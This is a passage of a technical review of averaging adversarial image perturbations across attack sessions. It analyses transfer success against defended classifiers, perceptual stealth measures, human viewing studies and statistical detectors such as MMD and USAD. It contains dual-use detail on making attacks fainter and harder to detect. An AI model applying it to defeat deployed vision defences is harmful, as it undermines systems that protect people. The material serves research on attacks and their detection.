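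Their similarity measurements partly support the model of a shared part plus noise. Within the object's outline, single-network perturbations from different attacks had cosine similarities (a measure of how closely two directions agree) between 0.13 and 0.31. Averaging across networks, without the noisy copies, raised the range to between 0.40 and 0.58. If all the attacks had the same shared part and differed only by noise, averaging over 270 networks should have brought the similarities close to 1. Some of the difference between the attacks must therefore be systematic, and averaging over more sessions won't remove it.

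The same caution applies to ρ, because the part shared by ten sessions on one surrogate includes that surrogate's quirks, which survive averaging whether or not they affect the target. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group behind AES, reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.006 between gradients from different surrogates. If finished perturbations were equally dissimilar, averaging them across ten surrogates would give an r of about 0.11, much lower than any estimate for repeated sessions on one surrogate.

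### Transfer mostly improves

The linear approximation explains how an attack can survive averaging, but not why its success rate would rise. Averaging keeps the mean effect and removes the random part, whether that part helped or hurt the attack. When an attack fools the target on only a quarter of pictures, many of its successes may come from sessions whose random part happened to help, so averaging could lower the success rate.

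Yang and colleagues found that the attack success rate usually rises. They computed perturbations on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and tested them on ten targets, nine of which had defences. DIM's average success rate rose from 25.7% to 37.3%. The table gives the results for all ten attacks, with the correlations estimated from PSNR.

| Attack | What it does | Rise in PSNR (dB) | Estimated ρ | Success, single (%) | Success, averaged (%) |
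|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | randomly resizes the picture | 5.0 | 0.24 | 25.7 | 37.3 |
| SSA | alters the picture's frequency content | 3.7 | 0.37 | 46.0 | 56.5 |
| PGN | looks for flat regions of the loss | 3.3 | 0.41 | 54.5 | 61.9 |
| Admix | mixes in other pictures | 2.8 | 0.47 | 36.9 | 46.3 |
| NAA | disrupts important neurons | 2.4 | 0.52 | 43.2 | 52.6 |
| NI | adds a look-ahead step to momentum | 2.3 | 0.54 | 19.3 | 24.2 |
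| FIA | disrupts important internal features | 2.2 | 0.56 | 31.2 | 40.1 |
| SIM | uses dimmed copies of the picture | 1.8 | 0.63 | 32.1 | 38.9 |
| MI | accumulates past gradients | 1.7 | 0.64 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
| VMI | adds neighbouring gradients to MI | 0.5 | 0.87 | 33.5 | 37.2 |

Attacks whose sessions differ more tend to gain more from averaging. Across the ten attacks, the correlation between the estimated ρ and the gain in percentage points is about −0.8. Wortsman and colleagues similarly found that averaging the weights of two fine-tuned networks helped more when the angle between them was larger. The sample is small and the attacks' starting success rates are very different, but one would expect this pattern if the gain comes from cancelling session-specific noise.

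Noise cancellation would also explain why DIM's gains level off after about ten sessions, since little session-specific noise would remain by then. Averaging one MI perturbation with one NI perturbation, both computed on four surrogates together, raised the average success rate from about 36% for each alone to 44.0%. The PSNR scores imply a correlation of about 0.44 between the two perturbations.

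Extra computation can strengthen an attack more when it is used within a session than when it is used to average several sessions afterwards. Averaging ten sessions of MI raises its success rate from 18.3% to 22.0%, while a single session of VMI, which computes about 20 gradients per step, reaches 33.5%. VMI's perturbation is also less faint, so a defender who prepares only for faint averages could miss the more successful attack.

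Averaging helps more against some defences than others. Averaged DIM perturbations fooled a model protected by a learned denoiser 39.1% of the time, compared with 16.0% for single perturbations. Perhaps a denoiser trained on ordinary perturbations detects less of a faint one, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. Against a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels, success rose only from 30.7% to 32.3%. It also rose only slightly, from 18.5% to 21.8%, against another defence that tries to clean the image, so averaging does not defeat every method of this kind.

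Averaging sometimes weakened the attack. PGN-DIM, which combines PGN with random resizing, fooled the Swin Transformer 74.2% of the time with single perturbations and 68.2% with averages, though averaging raised its success rate on all nine other targets. PGN alone also did worse against Swin after averaging, whichever surrogate Yang and colleagues used. They mention only attacks involving PGN as exceptions, but their results include others. SSA's success rate, for example, fell from 64.2% to 61.3% when transferring from Inception-v4 to Swin.

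The curvature of the loss can account for both the gains and the losses. If the target's loss is quadratic near the image, with a matrix of second derivatives H, then

$$L(x+\bar\delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(x+\delta_i)-\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^{\top}H(\delta_i-\bar\delta)$$

where δ̄ is the averaged perturbation. The last term measures curvature along the directions in which the sessions differ. If the loss curves downwards there, as it does around the top of a hill, the average has a higher loss than the sessions have on average. If the loss curves upwards, as on the floor of a valley, the average does worse. Disagreement between sessions increases the size of this term but does not determine its sign.

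### Do the sessions lie on the same hill?

Yang and colleagues assume that all the sessions lie on the same hill of high loss, which they call an "error basin". This amounts to assuming that the curvature is favourable. Their evidence is that MI sessions have similar success rates and losses on four defended targets, but this does not cover the points between sessions. Two sessions could each have a loss of 1.1 while the loss at their midpoint is 0.4. The published losses are also averages over 1,000 pictures, so they could match even if the sessions differed widely on individual pictures. These losses come only from MI, whose sessions agree fairly closely. The assumption is more doubtful for DIM, whose sessions are much further apart.

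Research on network weights has a standard measure for the missing evidence, the loss barrier. *BUMP*, a paper on what happens between trained networks, gives the definition for two networks Θ_A and Θ_B with similar losses (*BUMP* (2026) takes it from earlier work by Frankle and colleagues):

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\Theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

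The loss barrier between two networks is the highest loss on the straight line between them, minus the mean loss at its ends. An attacker wants a high loss, so the equivalent is the depth of the lowest dip in loss between two perturbed images. Measuring it would require no new attack, only running the target model on a series of blends of the two images.

Loss barriers between networks are common. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that the midpoint between two independently trained networks often has a very high loss. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for some kinds of network, the barrier between two equally good solutions can be arbitrarily large. The loss usually stays low along the straight line between two networks only if they shared their early training or if someone has rearranged the neurons of one to match the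 other.

The best argument that the sessions climb the same hill is that they all start from the same clean picture and increase the loss of the same surrogate. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights generally had no barrier between them, a finding that inspired model soups. But Wortsman and colleagues introduced the greedy version of model soups partly because some fine-tuned networks, such as those trained with large steps, might end up in a different basin.

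Loss barriers also occur between images. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) blended pairs of images that an ImageNet classifier assigned to the same class with low loss. Across 5,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, the median peak loss along the line between them was 1.79. When one image was adversarial and made from a photograph of another class, the median peak was 5.99. A small adjustment to the worst blend often brought its loss back down, but plain averaging makes no such adjustment.

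These results show that a barrier can lie between two images with equal losses, but not that one exists between AES sessions. Vrabel and colleagues blended different photographs, whereas two sessions on the same picture with a budget of 16 differ by at most 32 levels at any position. A barrier is less likely between images this close, but still possible, since adversarial examples exist because the loss can change sharply within 16 levels.

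The plots by Zeng and colleagues come closer to a direct check. In them, the average lay nearer the centre of the high-scoring region. But the plots cover only a few pictures, and the averages come from snapshots of a single session.

For separate sessions, the improvement in transfer is still the best evidence that averages avoid deep dips, since an average in a deep dip would be unlikely to fool models on more pictures than the perturbations used to make it. However, the PGN-DIM results suggest that whether an average falls in a dip depends on the target as well as on the sessions. The same averaged images did better than single ones on nine targets and worse on Swin, a transformer. Yang and colleagues compared losses on only four targets, all convolutional networks of the Inception family, so their comparison could not have revealed a dip that appears only on a transformer.

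## Visibility: what image measures and human viewers register

How visible a change is depends on where it falls in the image as well as how strong it is. Noise that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in grass, even though the PSNR is the same. Researchers therefore also use measures that follow human vision more closely, such as SSIM and LPIPS. Yang and colleagues used both to support their claim of better stealthiness, along with PSNR and FID, which compares whole sets of images.

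### Two measures of similarity

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images x and y in small windows, typically 11 pixels wide. In each window it combines differences in mean brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean pixel value in the window, σ² is the variance and σ_xy is the covariance between the two images. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, keep the ratio stable in dark or flat windows. The image's score is the mean over all windows, and a score of 1 means the images are identical.

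In a uniform grey window of brightness 128, pixel changes that alternate between +16 and −16 lower SSIM to 0.19. In a strongly textured window, with a pixel standard deviation of 50, the same changes leave it at about 0.95. This fits the everyday experience that texture hides noise. But raising every pixel in the grey window by 16 leaves SSIM at 0.99, although the mean-square error is the same in all three cases. SSIM hardly responds to changes that vary slowly across a picture, so a soft, pale blotch in a sky can score well and still be easy to see.

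LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a trained image network and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them at several layers. Its designers weighted the features to match people's judgements of which distorted image looks closer to an original. A lower score means the images are more similar, and 0 means no difference. LPIPS can respond to changes in texture and shape that SSIM misses. However, adversarial perturbations work by disturbing the features of networks like the one inside LPIPS, so the score may also rise for a change that nobody can see.

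Both measures need the clean original, which someone inspecting a suspicious image usually lacks.

### Scores for averaged perturbations

All ten attacks that Yang and colleagues tested scored better after averaging. The table shows eight of them, with averages of ten sessions that used slightly different settings.

| Attack | PSNR, averaged (dB) | SSIM, single | SSIM, averaged | LPIPS, single | LPIPS, averaged |
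|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 31.9 | 0.669 | 0.850 | 0.133 | 0.061 |
| SSA | 30.4 | 0.663 | 0.851 | 0.130 | 0.064 |
| PGN | 29.9 | 0.673 | 0.849 | 0.127 | 0.066 |
| Admix | 29.6 | 0.670 | 0.808 | 0.134 | 0.081 |
| NI | 29.3 | 0.665 | 0.759 | 0.139 | 0.099 |
| NAA | 29.0 | 0.670 | 0.785 | 0.137 | 0.094 |
| MI | 28.6 | 0.669 | 0.744 | 0.135 | 0.104 |
| VMI | 27.6 | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.126 | 0.117 |

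VMI gains very little, as expected when its sessions produce such similar perturbations. DIM gains the most in PSNR, but its average has almost the same SSIM as PGN's, even though the mean-square error of PGN's average is about 60% higher. The two attacks had similar scores at similar strength before averaging, so averaging seems to have changed the arrangement of PGN's perturbation as well as its size. The part common to PGN's sessions may vary more slowly across the picture or lie mainly in textured areas. Either would raise SSIM, but only the texture explanation would clearly make the change harder to see.

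Averaging images from two different attacks also improves the scores. The MI and NI images have SSIM scores of 0.672 and 0.665, and their average scores 0.726. LPIPS falls from about 0.14 for each to 0.11. Averaging these two images gives roughly three-quarters of the SSIM gain from averaging ten MI sessions, probably because the results of two different attacks differ more than those of repeated runs of one. Averaging a SIM image with an Admix image raises SSIM by a similar amount, from about 0.67 to 0.73.

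Yang and colleagues also cite attention maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influence a classifier. For Admix, the map is more concentrated after averaging, which they take as a sign of better stealthiness. But the map comes from a ResNet-50 classifier, so it is weak evidence about what people notice.

### Comparing at equal size and at equal success

All these comparisons use a budget of 16, but the size of the perturbation varies. Multiplying a perturbation by a number below 1 improves the adversarial image's scores. For DIM, a factor of 0.56 would give a single perturbation the same mean-square error, and therefore the same PSNR, as the average. Its largest change would be about 9 levels. SSIM and LPIPS would improve too, but by an unknown amount, because Yang and colleagues did not test scaled-down perturbations. Their scores therefore show that averaged perturbations are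 fainter than single ones, but not that averaging makes a perturbation of a given size less visible.

Either perturbation could turn out to be more visible in the missing comparison. A scaled-down perturbation changes many pixels by moderate amounts, while an averaged one can change some pixels by the full 16 levels and leave others almost untouched. The averaged one might be more visible if viewers notice the isolated strong changes, or less visible if those changes fall on edges and textures that hide them.

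Scaling down single DIM perturbations would also weaken the attack. Even at full strength, they transfer less well than the averages, and they would presumably do worse at just over half strength. To match the averages' success rate, they would probably need a budget above 16, which would make them even more visible. At equal success rates, then, averaging looks better than it does in the published scores.

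Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, argue that researchers should compare transfer attacks in this way. At a fixed budget, the attacks that transfer best tend to look worst. Dai and colleagues cite a benchmark of 23 transfer attacks in which almost all the representative methods had worse image quality than plain PGD at a budget of 16. They then varied the budget from 2 to 32 and compared attacks at equal success rates. The stronger attacks now scored better on almost all the quality measures, because they could reach the same success rate with a smaller budget. (Their success rates include the surrogate itself along with seven other models, so they don't measure transfer alone.)

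A harder test for averaging would compare ten averaged DIM sessions with a stronger attack run once at a smaller budget, since an attacker could use either to make a faint perturbation. A single PGN perturbation fools the targets 54.5% of the time at a budget of 16. At a budget of 9, it would be about as faint as the DIM average, which succeeds 37.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues did not vary the budget, so their results don't show which of the two would succeed more often.

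Dai and colleagues also attribute the poor appearance of strong attacks to the many pixel values that end at the limit of the budget, which produce coloured speckle and rings around edges. Their method discourages large peak changes while it computes the perturbation. At a budget of 16, it improved LPIPS by 17% on average without lowering the success rate, and by 31% for MI. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, averaging ten MI sessions improved LPIPS by 23%, though on a different surrogate. Averaging also pulls many values away from the limit, so it may reduce speckle for the same reason.

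### What viewers notice

Yang and colleagues did not show their images to viewers. The closest evidence comes from studies of single perturbations. In the largest, *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) implemented 20 attacks on six image datasets and scored the results with 24 measures. Ten of the attacks were ordinary adversarial examples, mostly with a perturbation budget of 8. The other ten were backdoors, in which a model is trained to respond to a planted trigger such as a small patch.

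They then surveyed computer science students at three institutions, collecting 1,526 responses and 30,369 judgements. Each questionnaire used one of three viewing conditions and contained 20 images or pairs of images. The last three columns of the table show how closely each measure's ranking of the attacks matched the viewers' detection rates, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| What viewers saw | Adversarial images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | Match, PSNR | Match, SSIM | Match, LPIPS |
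|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image beside its original | 75.9 | 5.2 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The image, with three clean examples from the same dataset | 62.2 | 12.5 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| The image alone | 67.9 | 23.7 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the last row that viewers unfamiliar with a dataset are not easier to fool. That seems too generous, because viewers without clean examples were more suspicious and less accurate, flagging 6 percentage points more of the adversarial images but 11 points more of the clean ones.

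The measures match viewers better when the comparison covers only attacks that spread noise over the whole image. PSNR's match is 0.80 when viewers have clean examples and 0.75 when they don't, and LPIPS does about as well. This supports the basic claim for averaging. If a DIM average is still ordinary noise, its higher scores probably do mean that people notice it less.

Viewers may still notice an averaged perturbation fairly often. In Liu and colleagues' study, an improved version of PGD at a budget of 8 had a PSNR of 31.92 dB, almost the same as the DIM average (31.94 dB). Viewers who had clean examples flagged ordinary adversarial images 49.4% of the time on average, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget of 8 is too strong to go unnoticed. The MI average, at 28.6 dB, is stronger than any of the ordinary noise attacks in that study.

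The 49.4% figure is probably too high for large photographs. Most of the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the survey enlarged them fourfold, which also enlarged the noise. Viewers found noise easy to spot on plain backgrounds, such as a white wall, but harder to spot in detailed ImageNet pictures.

A smaller recent study, *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026), used the full budget of 16. Eight people viewed 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks, one at a time, and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged clean images to be original 91.5% of the time. They judged images from P2FA and GI-FGSM, two attacks that change pixels directly, to be original 11.5% and 19.2% of the time. The rate was 57.0% for DiffAttack, which makes its changes with an image-generating diffusion model.

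PSNR and SSIM both rank DiffAttack below P2FA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack's PSNR is 23.3 dB and P2FA's is 26.9 dB, yet viewers accepted DiffAttack's images as original five times as often. LPIPS, where lower is better, matches the viewers' ranking of this pair (0.124 for DiffAttack and 0.232 for P2FA) but wrongly ranks P2FA above GI-FGSM. A control in the same study also shows that PSNR can be misleading. Shaar and colleagues passed unattacked photographs through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The rebuilt photographs had a PSNR of only 26.0 dB, lower than that of P2FA's adversarial images.

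Eight viewers are too few for precise rates, and four-fifths of the images they saw were adversarial, so they had many chances to learn what the noise looked like. Still, viewers flagged nearly nine in ten of P2FA's images, which have the same PSNR as single DIM perturbations. People would probably notice most single DIM perturbations too, and averaging would probably make them much less noticeable, but not invisible. Averaging raises VMI's PSNR by only half a decibel, so it would probably make little difference to viewers.

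LPIPS scores are hard to compare between the two papers. At the same PSNR, Yang and colleagues report 0.133 for DIM and Shaar and colleagues report 0.232 for P2FA. The attacks and pictures differ, and the network used to compute LPIPS may differ too. An LPIPS of 0.06 for an average is therefore weak evidence about visibility unless it is compared with other scores from the same experiment.

### Smooth changes can be easier to see

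Removing fine detail from a perturbation may make it more visible at the same budget. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) restricted a momentum attack to the lowest 18% of spatial frequency components. At a budget of 16, it found the changes perceptible, although objects remained easy to recognise, and described unrestricted perturbations of the same budget as imperceptible.

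The researchers based both judgements on their own inspection of example images. Viewers in Shaar and colleagues' study noticed unrestricted perturbations most of the time, so "imperceptible" was probably too strong. The comparison between the two kinds is more believable, because neighbouring changes in fine noise partly cancel when the eye blurs them together, while a broad change in brightness or colour remains.

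The attack that Shaar and colleagues proposed alters the compressed version of an image inside an autoencoder, which produces mostly low-frequency changes that follow the objects in the picture. Viewers judged its images original 19.0% of the time, about the same as for GI-FGSM, although its mean-square error was more than twice as large. Some of that error arises when the autoencoder reconstructs the image and may be hard to see. A smooth change may also be less noticeable when it follows the shapes in the picture than when it forms a blotch on a plain background.

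Smoothing also makes this attack less successful. When Shaar and colleagues repeatedly blurred the changes to the compressed image, SSIM rose from 0.614 to 0.767 and LPIPS fell from 0.369 to 0.204, but the average success rate dropped from 96.8% to 82.0%. Averaging across sessions, by contrast, usually improved both appearance and transfer.

### Recognisable shapes in an averaged perturbation

Averaging can also make a perturbation more meaningful to people. In the viewing test by Menn and colleagues, single perturbations looked like noise, but averaging 2,700 of them produced an inverted copy clear enough that people could usually name the object.

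Twelve people judged each average and were right about 81% of the time (leaving out the best and worst scores), compared with 5% for guessing. To test single-network perturbations, Menn and colleagues used VGG-16, a classifier they had kept out of the averaging, rather than human viewers. VGG-16 named the right class for 5.5% of the single-network perturbations, no better than chance, and for 56.0% of the averages.

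The shapes remained, though less distinct, when Menn and colleagues used the 270 networks without noisy copies of the input pictures, so the added noise did not produce them. Clipping could also have caused such shapes, because it only lets white pixels get darker, which leaves a faint negative of the picture in the perturbation. Menn and colleagues therefore did not clip their images. Attacks that produce valid image files have to clip, so anyone looking for such shapes in AES averages would have to allow for this effect.

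Participants saw the perturbations under very different conditions from someone looking at an adversarial image, so these results do not necessarily contradict the idea that averaging makes a perturbation stealthier. Menn and colleagues removed the picture, reversed the sign of the perturbation and stretched its values to match the brightness and contrast of ordinary photographs. The original perturbations changed no pixel value by more than about 5 levels, while pixel values in ImageNet photographs typically vary by more than 50, so the stretching made the perturbations at least ten times as strong.

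Stretching the isolated perturbation to a fixed contrast cancels the effect of averaging on its size. In the image, visibility depends partly on the perturbation's overall strength, which falls as the differences between sessions average out. After stretching, visibility depends on the share of the perturbation that forms a consistent pattern. In the model of a shared part plus session-specific noise, that share is ρ for a single perturbation and ρ/r for an average. If ρ is 0.05, averaging 2,700 perturbations with unrelated noise would shrink the typical change to 22% of its original size but raise the shared part's fraction of the mean square from 5% to 99%.

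The shared pattern is also hard to see in the picture itself. Suppose an animal has stripes with pixel values of 100 and 140, and the averaged perturbation changes them to 102 and 138. The stripes remain, with their contrast reduced from 40 levels to 36, and a viewer without the original would have little reason to suspect a change. Isolating the perturbation, reversing its sign and multiplying it by ten produces a clear set of stripes 40 levels apart.

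Targeted attacks can add features as well as weaken existing ones. When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations meant to turn a hen into a cock, the crest became larger and redder. They amplified the perturbations before adding them to the pictures, so the effect would have been much subtler at the original strength. For unrelated classes, such as a car and a snake, the networks' perturbations make many different changes, which averaging tends to cancel.

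Restoring an averaged perturbation to full strength makes it easier to see. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, an earlier study on small images, Menn and Lee (2022) reset every value of their averages to the same magnitude, about 8 levels for colour pictures. The resulting images differed noticeably from the originals, but not enough to change what people thought they showed. Viewed on their own, the averages also had halos around some objects, which Menn and Lee could not explain.

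AES averages may not contain such clear shapes. Estimates from PSNR suggest that averaging ten DIM sessions raises the shared fraction from 24% to about 76%, which leaves much less noise. But the shared part still includes quirks of the single surrogate, and averaging over 270 networks would remove many of them. A defender could not use the same procedure to look for the shapes, because isolating the perturbation requires the clean image.

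## Statistical stealthiness: telling distributions apart

A detector can succeed only if adversarial images, taken as a group, differ from clean ones. If P is the distribution of clean images and Q the distribution of adversarial ones, the largest gap that any test can achieve between its true positive rate and its false positive rate is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,\big|Q(A)-P(A)\big|$$

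Here A is any set of images that a test might flag. No test does better than guessing when the distance is 0, and some test separates the two groups perfectly when it is 1. A smaller distance means greater statistical stealthiness.

A working attack cannot bring the distance between the clean and adversarial distributions down to 0. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of clean images and 40% of adversarial ones. The mislabeled images form a set A whose probability differs by 0.35 between the two distributions, so the distance is at least 0.35. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued along these lines in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must differ from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. Averaging usually raises the success rate, so it also raises this minimum distance, however faint the perturbation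 becomes. But the defender can't use set A as a detector, because checking whether the classifier is wrong requires the correct label, which the defender doesn't have. In practice, detection depends on how much of the difference a test can find without that label.

### Hidden from people, hidden from tests

A perturbation can be invisible to people but easy for a statistical test to detect. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, attacked a vision transformer with a budget of 1, meaning that no pixel value changed by more than one brightness level out of 255. Their test flagged essentially every batch of 50 such images for each of five attacks.

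A change that people can see may also escape a statistical test. Grosse and colleagues attacked a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits in images 28 pixels wide. The attack changed one pixel on average, and a stray grey or white dot on a black background can be plain to see. Yet their main test could not reliably distinguish the altered digits from ordinary ones, even with 500 of them. The measured distance from the training digits was 0.100 for the altered digits and 0.105 for unaltered test digits. But when they ran the test on each class of digit separately, one version needed only 50 examples to detect the altered digits. A single test's failure to detect an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack is stealthy.

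### An idealised detector

An artificial example shows how detection depends on the size of a perturbation. Suppose the detector has an exact copy of the noise-free scene, and every clean image is that scene plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of its n values. Subtracting the scene from an input image leaves a remainder z, which is either noise alone or noise plus the perturbation δ.

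If the detector also knows the perturbation's pattern, its best score is z·δ/(σ‖δ‖), which measures how strongly the pattern is present. The score has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for clean images. For adversarial images the mean is

$$d_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}$$

The distance d between the two means, in standard deviations, is proportional to the L2 norm. The AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

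A detector that knows only the perturbation's energy (its squared L2 norm) can add up the squares of the values in z. For clean images this sum has a standard deviation of σ²√(2n), and the perturbation raises its mean by ‖δ‖². For a faint perturbation, the separation is therefore about

$$d_{\text{energy}}\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2n}}$$

Averaging multiplies the perturbation's squared norm by r. Published image-quality scores imply that r is 0.314 for ten sessions of DIM. The first separation is multiplied by √r, or 0.56, and the second by r. If both start at 3, they fall to 1.68 and 0.94.

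| Separation before averaging | AUC before | AUC after, pattern known | AUC after, only energy known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Shrinking the perturbation reduces a detector's performance more when the detector has less information about the perturbation. The drop also depends on the detector's initial separation, and the pattern detector's performance declines only slightly when it starts from a separation of 6.

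Multiplying a single perturbation by 0.56 would lower both separations by exactly as much, so averaging improves stealth only by making the perturbation smaller. Averaging would be worse than this scaling against a detector tuned only to the part of the perturbation that all sessions share, because averaging leaves that part at full strength. With DIM's estimated session correlation of 0.24 and the same starting separation of 3, this detector has an AUC of about 0.85 both before and after averaging. Scaling down a single perturbation would lower it to about 0.72. Such a detector would be hard to build, because the shared part depends on the picture and on the attacker's surrogate.

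None of these AUCs predicts how a real detector would perform. In a 224-by-224 image, a single DIM perturbation has an L2 norm of about 4,500. Against noise of 5 levels, the pattern detector would have a separation of about 900, so detection would be trivial. Real perturbations are hard to detect mainly because the defender doesn't know the clean scene, and real scenes contain edges and textures that can resemble a perturbation.

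### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test avoids this problem by comparing a batch of incoming images, the query batch, with a separate reference set of clean images.

Most of these tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/h²), which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width h. The squared MMD adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between groups:

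$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The x's are reference images, the y's are query images, and each bar is a mean over pairs of different images. If both groups come from the same source, images resemble the other group as much as their own, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose a single number describes each image. The reference images have the values 0 and 1, the query images have 2 and 3, and h is 1. The similarity within each group is 0.37 and the average similarity between groups is 0.10, so the squared MMD is 0.53.

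To judge whether 0.53 is large, the test pools the images, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and recalculates. The four values here can be paired in two other ways. Grouping 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives −0.52, and grouping 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 gives −0.02. (The estimate can be negative even though the true quantity can't.) The observed grouping gives the largest value, but this would happen one time in three by chance, so a test on four images can never reach significance at the 5% level.

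Larger groups can be split in too many ways to try them all, so the test samples some splits at random. Zhou and colleagues use 100 shuffles and a 5% significance level, so their test raises an alarm only if at most four of the shuffled values equal or exceed the observed one. This threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% whichever statistic the test uses, provided the images are independent and clean queries come from the same source as the reference set.

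The reference set has to match the images that the system normally receives. The test's null hypothesis is only that the reference and incoming images have the same distribution. A new camera or a change of season also alters the distribution of incoming images, so it can trigger an alarm when there is no attack.

### From pixels to the classifier's features

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues applied an MMD test directly to input values. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. On handwritten digits, confident detection required 50 examples for the fast gradient sign method and 100 for an attack that altered about 16 pixels.

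They also found that the discrepancy shrinks as the perturbation gets smaller. The MMD between altered and training digits was 0.603 at a budget of about 70 brightness levels and 0.281 at about 18, compared with 0.105 for clean test digits. Even the smaller budget is above the 16 levels used for AES, and digits on a plain background are much simpler than photographs, so good results on them are weak evidence about natural images.

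Carlini and Wagner reported in the same year that the test failed to detect adversarial examples. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 photographs with six attacks, found the same failure and traced it to three causes. First, a Gaussian kernel on pixels is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. Second, the earlier researchers had not tuned the kernel's width. Third, the permutation threshold assumes that the images are independent, but an attacker can submit dependent ones.

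SAMMD (semantic-aware maximum mean discrepancy) compares images by the classifier's features, the numbers in a layer near its output. Adversarial images may look ordinary pixel by pixel, but they have to disturb these features to change the label. SAMMD splits the data in two, uses one part to choose the kernel settings with the highest estimated power, and runs the test on the other. Instead of shuffling, it uses a resampling method called the wild bootstrap, which allows for dependence between images.

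With sets of 500 images and perturbation budgets from 6 to 20, SAMMD had more power than the competing tests. It also worked when the attack and the features came from different networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transfer, since a perturbation made on one network also disturbs the features of another. Averaged perturbations transfer better than single ones, which may make them easier for a feature-based test to detect.

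Gao and colleagues made four adversarial versions of each photograph and measured more dependence in the resulting set than among clean images. An ordinary permutation test then produced too many false alarms when both groups came from the same source. An attacker creates this kind of dependence by submitting the separate results of ten sessions, but not by submitting only their average. Clean images can also be dependent, for example when they are successive frames from one camera, and a defender who ignores this could get false alarms without any attack.

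### USAD and shrinking perturbations

Waiting for 500 images is impractical for many systems. Zhou and colleagues found that an MMD test on classifier features had a power of 91% with 100 adversarial images, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. They argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the features' average position, whereas attacks often change how the features are spread. Their method, USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection), published in June 2026, replaces MMD with two other statistics.

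The first, variance discrepancy, compares how spread out the image features are in each group. With a Gaussian kernel, a group's spread V is 1 minus the average similarity between its different images, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads, (V_P − V_Q)².

The second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures how unstable each image's features are. USAD makes 200 copies of each image, adds random noise of about one brightness level to each copy, and records how the features vary together across the copies. It then compares these patterns between the two groups, using the same formula as MMD. The idea is that adversarial images often lie close to a boundary between classes, where a little noise changes the features more.

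USAD combines the two statistics, accounting for how they vary together on clean data, and sets its threshold by permutation. On CIFAR-10, with batches of only ten PGD examples at a budget of 4, its power was 100%, compared with 75% for the best of three tests that combine several kernels and 29% for SAMMD. The variance discrepancy alone also reached 100%, while the covariance statistic alone reached 49%, so nearly all the power in that experiment came from the spread of the features.

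No one appears to have run USAD on averaged perturbations. The nearest evidence comes from tests against PGD at decreasing budgets. The table shows the power, in percent, of SAMMD and USAD in these tests, with batches of 50.

| Budget | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: SAMMD | USAD | ResNet-50, ImageNet: SAMMD | USAD | Vision transformer, ImageNet: SAMMD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
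| 6 | 93 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 83 | 100 | 45 | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 38 | 100 | 27 | 93 | 82 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 93 | 17 | 81 | 61 | 100 |
| 1 | 19 | 66 | 9 | 22 | 55 | 100 |

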